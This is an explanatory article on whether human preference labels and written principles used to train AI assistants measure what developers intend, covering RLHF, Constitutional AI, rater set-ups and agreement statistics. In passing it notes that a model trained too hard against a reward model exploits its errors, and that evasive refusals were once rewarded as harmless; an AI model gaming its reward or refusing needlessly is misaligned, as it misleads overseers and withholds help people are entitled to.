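# Measurement validity of human feedback used to write AI principles and preference labels

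## What human feedback is asked to measure

Developers of AI chat assistants use two kinds of human judgement to decide how the assistants should behave. People compare or score a model's responses, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they favour. People also propose, vote on or explain principles, which are sentences in ordinary language about how a model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow them. Measurement validity concerns whether these judgements capture what the developer takes them to capture. For example, a person may choose one response over another because it is more helpful, or only because it is longer. Survey researchers and psychologists have worked on such problems for about sixty years, but their methods have entered AI research slowly. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed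 95 papers and found it still unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective preferences and values.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for language-model responses, for raters who had scored an identical response more than once. When a user typed "Hello" and the model returned the greeting and offered help, one rater scored the response 10, 50 and 100 on three different occasions.

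A developer who wants to train on that record has to decide how to interpret it. The rater may have had no view about the greeting and filled in a number because the form required one. The greeting may have seemed curt on one day and pleasantly brief on another, or the 10 may have been a slip. Ghafouri and colleagues favour the first explanation, because a routine greeting gives people little to have a preference about. That is plausible, but three ratings aren't enough to prove it. What a model would learn from them depends on how training turns a judgement into a reward.

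### From a rater's choice to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after testing their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their skill at spotting harmful text.

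The work had three steps. First, the contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each comparison is a preference label, which records that a rater judged one response better than another. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single score that is higher the more likely raters would be to prefer it. In the last step, the assistant wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting far from its starting point, because a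 model trained too hard against a reward model learns to exploit its errors. No person labelled anything in this last step, so the raters' judgments affected the reinforcement learning only through the reward model's scores.

The link between a choice and a number is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it supposes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are noisy reflections of those strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

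P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. The probability would be 50% if the rewards were equal, and 88% if A's reward were higher by 2. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

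In training, the developer starts with the raters' choices and uses the formula to look for the rewards that make those choices most probable. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a choice that was given a low probability changes the rewards more. If raters choose A in three quarters of the comparisons between A and B, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

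Raters often record how strongly they prefer a response (one early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale), but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this to a binary choice before training. He also points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, so it may still be wrong.

Suppose the developer converts the rater's scores for the "Hello" response into comparisons with a rival greeting that the rater scored 40 every time. "Hello" wins two comparisons and loses one, so the same method gives a best-fitting difference in reward of the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Three raters with settled tastes would produce the same comparisons and the same 0.69 if two preferred "Hello" and one preferred the rival. A developer who kept only the comparisons could not tell whether they came from one person without an opinion or three people who firmly disagree.

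### Constitutional AI, and the labels that stayed human

Written principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of clicks, but they do not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the method that made such principles a training tool, aiming to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles for each of two phases, and together these make up the constitution.

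The first phase is critique and revision. The researchers took a model that earlier training had made helpful but not careful, and gave it prompts that invite harmful responses. When one prompt requested help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model named an app for doing so. The researchers then asked the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and it replied that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When they asked for a rewrite, the model advised against the hacking. The researchers ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a fresh model on the revised responses.

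The second phase resembles RLHF, except that a model rates the responses. The newly trained assistant writes two responses to a harmful prompt. A separate AI labeller receives the prompt, both responses and one principle, again drawn at random, and answers a multiple-choice question about which response is better. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities that the labeller assigns to the two options become the preference label. When the researchers had the labeller write out its reasoning first, it put nearly all the probability on one option every time, and the trained assistant drifted towards extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60% worked better, but it means that the recorded strength of preference partly reflects a training decision.

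Human judgement enters principle-based training at four points. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts that invite harmful responses. Human helpfulness labels shaped the model that wrote the critiques. The reward model learned from 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, along with 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. Crowdworkers then judged whether the training had succeeded, in more than 18,000 further comparisons.

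| Point of entry | Who judged in the 2022 study | What a developer takes the judgement to show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing principles | Anthropic's researchers | The sentence describes behaviour that people want |
| Selecting principles | The same researchers | The set covers what matters |
| Labelling responses | Crowdworkers for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | The chosen response is more helpful, or less harmful |
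| Checking the trained model | Crowdworkers | The model they prefer behaves better |

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes, and they thought a larger group of stakeholders should redo them. Anthropic later tried this with members of the public in a project called Collective Constitutional AI.

Human evaluations of harmlessness deserve more suspicion than they usually get. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers judging harmlessness had rewarded evasive responses, such as flat refusals. For the 2022 tests, the researchers told crowdworkers that when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engages and explains itself over an evasive one. The measured gap in harmlessness between Anthropic's helpful-only model and its model trained on human harm labels was then much smaller than before.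 Bai and colleagues suspect that the new instruction caused this, but they had also changed the company that supplied the workers, which may have contributed. Crowdworkers also found the constitutional model less harmful than the model trained on human harm labels. Some of that lead may exist because the crowdworkers judged both models under the new instruction, while the harm labels had been collected under the old one.

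Developers now mix human and AI preference labels. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human label at a dollar or more, and of an AI label at under a cent. Laboratories do not publish the proportions they use, and many still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some have moved to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. A person or model still has to choose the criteria, and an AI labeller then scores each response against them.

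### Constructs, reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' vocabulary for measurement problems into computer science. A construct is what someone sets out to measure. Helpfulness, harm and a person's values are constructs that nobody can observe directly. The developer observes a click or a number and infers the construct from it, using assumptions that may be wrong.

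If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy, someone who weighs 70 kilos will see 72 every morning. The scale is reliable because its readings agree, but they aren't a valid measure of the person's weight because they are wrong. Another scale might read 68 one morning and 73 the next, with no overall tendency to read high or low. Averaging many readings reduces the error from the second scale, but with the first it only makes the person more confident in the wrong weight.

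Jacobs and Wallach write the same point as an equation, in which each measurement is the true value plus an error. If errors of any given size are equally likely to fall above or below the true value, the average of many measurements approaches it. Their counter-example is height on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging more profiles would not remove the error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, makes the same distinction, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

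Only differences in reward matter for reward models, so a rater who scores every response two points too high does no harm. Errors do harm when they affect one kind of response more than others. If raters favor longer responses regardless of content, every comparison between a long response and a short one is biased toward the long one, and collecting more labels will only reinforce the bias in the reward model.

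Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are the reverse. The "Hello" case makes the claim about noise easy to accept. It is much less clear whether human labels are low in bias, and this matters more because spending more money can fix noise but not bias.

### What counts as evidence of validity

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. They treat it as a matter of degree, to be argued for with several kinds of evidence. Four kinds of evidence matter most for human feedback.

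A task has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. OpenAI's contractors at first judged whether a response was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that take less guesswork, such as whether a response denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. But a dangerous response that fits none of these categories is counted as harmless.

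Another kind of evidence for validity is agreement with an outside criterion, something that should correlate with the construct but wasn't used to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that lacked this agreement. American health systems used it to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs and used them as a proxy for need. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs differed from those of other patients with the same needs, so predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Black patients made up only 18% of the patients one such system selected.

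The same confusion arises with reward models. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their contractors and tested them on the others. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the other contractors 69.6% of the time. The reward therefore carries over to other raters whom the same company hired in the same way, but this accuracy does not show whether either group's choices track helpfulness. Agreement between two measures does not show that either is valid if both share a fault. For example, scores for the risk of reoffending that rely on arrest records tend to agree with one another, but all of them miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, an AI labeller trained on human labels may agree with human labels because it has learned the same errors.

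The "Hello" rater failed to supply evidence of stability. If what is being measured has not changed, a second measurement should be close to the first. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher of 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill doesn't change that much in a year, so the score was probably wrong. They caution that sometimes the construct really has changed. This applies to raters too, because people do change their minds.

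The last sort is equal meaning across groups, which psychometricians call measurement invariance. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If each rater applies their own reading consistently, repeating the question won't reveal the difference. The developer may then conclude from their disagreement that they want different things, when they actually interpreted the question differently.

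A harder problem is that some constructs have no agreed meaning. Some schools of measurement hold that nobody can validate a measure until people agree on one definition of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach require only that whoever builds the measure state which definition it follows. They argue that long technical disputes over fairness formulas were about values, and that the mathematics obscured this from the people with the most at stake. Harmlessness seems to be a similar construct. Anthropic's instruction about evasive responses reflected a value judgement about whether refusing without giving reasons counts as good behaviour, though it looked like a detail of test design.

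### The three assumptions

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, ordinary practice assumes that each rater has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The greeting example casts doubt on all three assumptions. The rater may have had no preference, the scale may have meant something different each time, and the average of 53 is close to neither the rating of 10 nor the rating of 100.

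Most of the recent argument is about how labels are combined. Researchers on pluralistic alignment object that disagreement often reflects real differences in values, which a single reward erases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this objection but think researchers should first ask whether the labels express preferences at all. In their view, the assumptions behind the labels hold well enough when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold lasting views, and do a task that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably meet these conditions, but judgements about political neutrality, emotional support or harm are less likely to.

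Statisticians can already give erratic raters less weight by adding a parameter for each rater to a Bradley–Terry model. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single allowance for noise is not enough, because a response with no information in it and a response that depends on the wording need different treatment. Having the same person answer the same item twice also makes it much easier to tell an erratic rater from an unusual one, but the more widely used datasets rarely include repeat answers.

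The better defence of current practice is that it works. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which would be unlikely if the labels were mostly noise. But this result still depends on raters' judgement, and many of those raters had also supplied the training labels. Stronger evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where answers can be checked against facts. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Responses to contested moral questions can't be checked this way, so a developer who wants to know whether the labels measure anything has to look at how raters produced them.

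## How preference labels are collected, and how the set-up changes the answers

Outsiders rarely see how raters produce preference labels. Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with all of its human preference data and collection methods. Most of what is known about how the set-up affects labels comes from academic experiments, and some of the best involve a related task, labelling hate speech.

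### Recruiting raters

Large developers usually buy labels from data vendors. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with a batch of labels arriving each week. The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand, then narrow the goals and methods during the first weeks. The developer throws away more of the early batches than the late ones. Annotators may therefore be answering slightly different questions in the second week and the sixth, even if their labels end up in the same file.

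Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the choice of raters matters. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from PRISM's American and British samples, let each group pick the model it had scored highest on average, and measured how much the wider population liked that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men picked models that the population liked less than those picked by groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people appeared to pick models that the population as a whole liked slightly more but non-white people liked less, a difference the overall average would have hidden.

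### Choosing prompts and responses

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts after one of three invitations: to ask about anything, about something that mattered to them, or about something on which people around them disagreed. The invitation changed both the topics and how the models ranked. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high on controversial prompts and much lower on unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who reports that raters prefer one model therefore needs to report the conversation topics too.

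Developers try to collect labels on responses from the model they are training or a closely related one. Models write differently, and Lambert reports that labels on other models' responses are less useful for training. But two responses from one model tend to be similar. In PRISM, raters gave closer scores to two responses from the same model than to responses from different models. The closer two responses are in quality, the more the set-up can affect which one a rater prefers.

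Developers also have to decide whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the responses. Lambert credits this question to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The concern is that people reward responses that flatter them. Having someone else judge would avoid this, but it is impractical in a long conversation because the next message depends on which response was chosen.

### The rater's own view or the developer's rule

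The instructions given to raters determine what a label measures. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling invites raters to give their own views, so the labels work as a survey of what people believe. Prescriptive labelling asks raters to set their own views aside and apply one standard, so that a model can learn to apply it consistently. They argue that dataset builders have usually acknowledged that raters differ without deciding what to do about it, and have ended up with partly subjective datasets that serve no clear purpose.

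Suppose a parent asks an assistant, "My 16-year-old wants a tattoo. Should I let her?" Response A advises the parent to agree. Response B sets out the considerations and leaves the decision to the parent. The developer has a rule that the assistant should not take sides in family disputes. Of 20 raters, 14 personally prefer A.

If the developer asks for the raters' own views, A wins by 14 to 6. If the developer tells them to apply the rule and they all do, B wins by 20 to 0. But the instruction might instead read, "Choose the better response, bearing in mind that the assistant should generally avoid taking sides." If ten raters treat this as a rule and choose B, while the other ten treat it as a suggestion, follow their own views and split 7 to 3 for A, B wins by 13 to 7.

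That 65% for B mostly measures how many raters took the instruction as binding. It doesn't estimate how many people like B, which is 30%, or how often the rule requires B, which is every time. Raters who never read the rule but preferred B by that margin would have produced the same 13 to 7 split. Hiring more raters in the same way wouldn't fix this.

The developer can't interpret the disagreement either. If the instruction was prescriptive, the seven people who chose A made a mistake or the rule was unclear, and the developer should fix whichever it was. If it was descriptive, they reported their views correctly, and correcting their labels would corrupt the data.

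Instructions that mix set criteria with raters' own judgement are easy to find. In 2022, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer an engaged response over an evasive one, but otherwise relied on their judgement. In an experiment on response formats in *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their subjective judgement.

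The right approach depends on what the labels are for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as a natural case for prescriptive labelling. A developer training a model on a constitution is in much the same position as a moderator enforcing a policy, while a developer who wants to know what the public thinks needs descriptive labels. For prescriptive labelling, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. Raters normally don't record this, so the link between rule and label is lost. In the tattoo example, this record would separate the ten raters who applied the rule from the ten who didn't, unless some decided on other grounds and cited the rule afterwards.

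### Choices and scores

A rater can choose between two responses, rank several, score each one, or mark each against a rubric. Developers mostly train on choices and rankings, and Lambert notes that they often keep scores only as supplementary information. Scores hold more information in principle, because a developer can derive a ranking from scores but not the reverse. This helps only if the scores raters give agree with the rankings they give.

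Bansal and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen workers saw both responses and either chose one or called them equal. Thirteen others scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. When the researchers converted the scores into choices, counting the higher-scored response as the chosen one, the two formats gave different results for about 59% of the pairs.

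Most of the disagreement between the two formats involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Some of the disagreement may also come from the raters, since different people used each format and people using the same format often disagreed. A fourth rater's choice matched the combined choice of three others 62.7% of the time, even counting half a match when only one of the two choices was a tie.

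Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-Turbo label about 42,000 pairs in both formats, so a change of rater can't explain the differences. The two formats still gave different results for 58% of the pairs, though the preference reversed in only 9%. The format therefore seems to matter, at least for a model from 2023. Most of the disagreements were in pairs of similar quality, which developers tend to produce when they compare a model with itself.

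The reason people answer differently is less clear. Bansal and colleagues report in their summary that raters gave denser responses higher scores when scoring one response at a time, but favoured accuracy when choosing between two. In the example they discuss in detail, however, the denser response won the comparison and lost points when scored alone. Raters may attend to different qualities in each format, but the evidence doesn't show which ones.

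The feedback format also affected how successful training appeared. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices and another on its scores, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human raters then compared these picks, and unselected Alpaca responses, with the responses of an older OpenAI model. When raters judged by choosing, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39.2%, and unselected responses 33.9%. When they judged by scoring, the choice-trained model's picks improved on unselected responses by 4.3 percentage points and the score-trained model's by 5. That difference is too small to mean much, but the choice-trained model no longer had a clear lead. A developer who both trains and tests with choices may partly be measuring how well the training and test formats match.

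### Comparisons and rubrics

It's hard to say which format is more accurate, because each one amounts to a definition of quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, dealt with this by using documents deliberately written to differ in quality. They took 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, from a private collection owned by the legal software company Harvey. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 versions at each of three levels, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance.

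They then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the rest came through a data company. For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one from each level, and either scored them against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task or compared them in all three possible pairs. Each lawyer switched methods with every new task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

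Comparisons took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for a rubric score. They also recovered the intended order better. The lawyers preferred the higher-level document in 66.9% of comparisons, while the rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers pooled all the judgements on a task into one ranking, its correlation with the intended ranking averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

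The first of those correlations overstates how well individual lawyers could tell the documents apart, because pooling made their judgments more accurate. If 15 people judge independently and each is right two thirds of the time, the majority is right about nine times in ten. Pooling improved the rubric scores little because most of the criteria didn't separate the levels. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the better and worse documents earned the same points.

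Agreement between the lawyers was modest. In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer chose the same quality level as the majority of the others who judged the same task and pair of levels. The lawyers mostly saw different versions, so they were usually not comparing the same two documents. Two randomly chosen lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

The more serious problem is length. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the higher-level document was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, but replaced the lower-level document with a new version longer than the excellent one. The rate at which the lawyers preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

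If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of that fall, or 13.3 points. At equal length, the lawyers would then prefer the excellent document 57% of the time, and length would account for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. That may not all be bias, because a longer legal analysis can contain more useful material, and lengthening a document may change its quality in other ways. Still, 57% is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, and the researchers reversed the lengths only for comparisons, not for rubrics.

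The timing also raises some doubt. Half of the original pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more. At 250 words a minute, reading just the extra words would take longer than the median comparison did. Each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so lawyers had already done some of the reading, but many must still have skimmed. Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document, may explain part of the time saved.

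Lawyers with seven years of experience or less picked the intended document about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, in which case their lower score reflects better judgement. The difference could also be due to chance, since the senior group had only seven lawyers.

On this evidence, comparisons are cheaper for getting an overall ranking. The case that comparisons capture quality better is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, and it depends on rubrics written for one company's benchmark. Rubrics also give the developer a record of why one response beat another, which a bare choice does not.

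### Ties, skipped questions and presentation order

Rating scales differ in whether they allow a tie. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. An eight-point scale has no middle option, so raters have to favor one response even if they compared the two and found them equal, or couldn't tell which was better.

Offering raters a tie option helps less than it might, because the usual training method can't use ties. The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner in each pair, so Bansal and colleagues removed every pair marked "equal" before training their reward model on choices, losing any information those ties held about how close the responses were. GPT-3.5-Turbo had marked 47% of its comparisons "equal", and the human raters 31%.

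A "don't know" option is rarer, though the lawyers in JudgmentBench had a similar choice because they could skip tasks outside their expertise. They skipped 22% of the time when asked to summarise a credit agreement for a regulatory filing, and never when asked to analyse conflicts in trial documents. A rater who couldn't skip would have had to judge the credit agreement task anyway, and the label would not show that it was a guess.

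Presentation order is easier to handle. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Human annotators might remember the first showing, so researchers usually randomise the order instead. In the length experiment, for example, Yang and colleagues randomised which document came first. If annotators tend to choose the first response, randomising prevents that tendency from favouring any particular kind of response, though the tendency still adds noise.

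### Wording and screen layout

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question can change the answers. In a classic example, people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite this example and note that questions of opinion are more sensitive to such changes than questions of fact. Respondents also save effort by settling for a good-enough answer, and some give wrong answers to finish sooner.

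Kern and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when people label data for training. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to one of five screen layouts and asked them to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five groups had the same 3,000 tweets, definitions and examples, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
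|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters gave a quarter more hate speech labels in the fourth layout than in the first. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It needs the fewest clicks, so Kern and colleagues suspect that most researchers use it. When raters went through all the tweets twice, they marked each problem more often if they looked for it in the first pass, possibly because they were tired by the second. These results don't show which layout is right, because nobody has an independent count of the hateful tweets.

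The researchers then trained small language models on each set of labels. Models trained on the single-screen labels predicted offensive language slightly less accurately than the others, at 77.2% (averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets) compared with 79.2 to 80.2%. Models did no better when tested on labels from the layout they had been trained on. These results may mean that the layout mainly changed how readily raters ticked a box, and had less effect on which tweets they found worst.

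The result may not carry over to preference labels that compare two responses. If a layout makes raters less likely to tick "harmful", it affects both responses in a pair, and the choice between them may come out the same. But developers also ask yes-or-no questions about single responses. OpenAI's question about whether a response denigrates a protected class has almost the same form as the questions about tweets, so the layout could directly change how much harm a developer records. Lambert says that the effect of subtle changes to comparison screens is not well studied.

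### When a model answers first

To save time, some developers have a model suggest a label for the rater to confirm or correct. Kern and colleagues warned in 2023 that raters might rely too heavily on the suggestion. In a column for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a controlled study, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics, that found they did. Crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the researchers later tested the same model against those labels, its performance appeared to improve. Such a test is circular even if the shift is small, and Tallam gives no figures for its size.

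Raters may also consult a model without telling anyone. PRISM discouraged participants from submitting text written by a language model, but this is a weak safeguard when people work at home. Checking how often raters agree with one another may not catch it either, because a model's choices can match theirs about as often as another person's do. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the combined choice of three human raters 60.5% of the time, and a fourth human matched it 62.7% of the time.

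The model's labels were somewhat distinguishable from people's, because it called more pairs equal and gave the top score of 7 to fewer than 5% of responses, while people gave that score often. But these patterns came from one model in 2023, and a worker could ask a model for fewer ties and more top scores. Researchers often check AI labellers by measuring how well they agree with people. Hidden AI labels would undermine this check, because some of those people would be using a similar model. Written answers seem at least as vulnerable, because a chatbot can write a plausible paragraph about someone's values as easily as it can pick a response.

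### How PRISM collected its scores

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they thought AI models should behave. Then 1,396 went on to talk to the models, and the researchers asked each for six conversations, two for each kind of invitation. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good because they designed the dataset to record participants' own judgments.

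Participants began each conversation by writing their own prompt. Up to four of 21 models responded, and the participant saw fewer responses if a model failed or took more than 30 seconds. The researchers had told the models to use 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the scores. The participant then scored each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The system recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed it, so that participants wouldn't anchor on their earlier numbers.

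The model with the highest score continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. From the second turn on, the participant saw two responses from that model and scored both as before. Conversations ran for at least two turns. Afterwards, participants rated statements about the model they had scored highest, such as whether its response was well written, and could mark a statement as not applicable. In total, they produced 68,371 scored responses in 8,011 conversations.

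Raters in PRISM scored responses as part of a set. They normally saw up to four opening responses, each from a different model, and in later turns they saw two from the same model. Bansal and colleagues had raters score two responses together, and compared the results with scores for the same responses shown alone. The implied winner, or tie, differed in 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as when raters chose between the responses instead of scoring them. A PRISM score may therefore partly reflect how a response compared with the others on the screen, even though it looks like an absolute grade. The opening scores also determined which model the participant would talk to next, so anyone who noticed this had a reason to score a favourite well above the rest.

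The rater who gave the same "Hello" response scores of 10, 50 and 100 may have seen it beside different responses each time. A plain greeting could look poor next to a warm, chatty greeting and excellent next to a refusal. Researchers need to check which other responses were on the screen before they treat the three scores as evidence that the rater had no opinion.

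## How consistent raters are with each other

Few preference datasets contain repeat answers from the same person, so developers mostly check raters against one another. They give some pairs of responses to two or more people and count how often those people choose the same response. High agreement suggests the labels are reliable, but low agreement is harder to interpret because it can come from careless raters or from careful raters who want different things.

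### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses.

| | Second rater chooses A | Second rater chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater chooses A | 45 | 20 |
| First rater chooses B | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 65 pairs, so their raw agreement is 0.65. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither rater had read the responses. The first rater chose A 65% of the time and the second 60%. Two people choosing at random at those rates would both land on A in 0.65 × 0.60 = 39% of pairs and on B in 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%, so the expected agreement is 0.53. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

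κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.65 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the expected disagreement is 47.1%, the chance that two choices drawn at random from all 200 (125 for A and 75 for B) would differ. The raters differed on 35% of pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.35/0.471, or about 0.26 again. The two coefficients are often close in simple cases like this one, but alpha also handles more than two raters, missing answers and graded scales.

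For graded scales, many researchers use a weighted version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. This makes sense for scores, but it can overstate agreement on preference labels. If one rater says A is slightly better and another says B is slightly better, weighted kappa applies only a small penalty, even though a reward model trained on binary choices receives two opposite labels.

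Both coefficients can also be low when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters check 100 responses for harm. Both call 90 of them safe and 2 harmful, and each flags 4 that the other passes. They agree 92% of the time, but they would agree 89% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha for this reason. The low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which responses are harmful. Of the ten responses that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only two. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement here for a developer who wants to catch harmful responses.

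### Published figures

The two best-known measurements come from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues compared crowdworkers with Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 examples from the company's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

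Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent set of human preference data released for models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest release in the series, which covers about 40,000 pairs. Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels in two older datasets, including MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four raters each.

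Other recent figures come from related tasks. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, 468 crowdworkers assessed single responses. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects graded documents for relevance to a search.

| Data | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | One contractor with another | 72.6% among those who supplied the training labels, 77.3% in a separate group |
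| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% |
| MultiPref, 2024 | One rater with another, without filtering | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | One rater with another, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| Support for human agency, 2025 | Each crowdworker with the average of the others | Alpha 0.320 |
| Relevance of documents, 2026 | A second panel of raters with the first panel's average grades | Rank correlation 0.773 |

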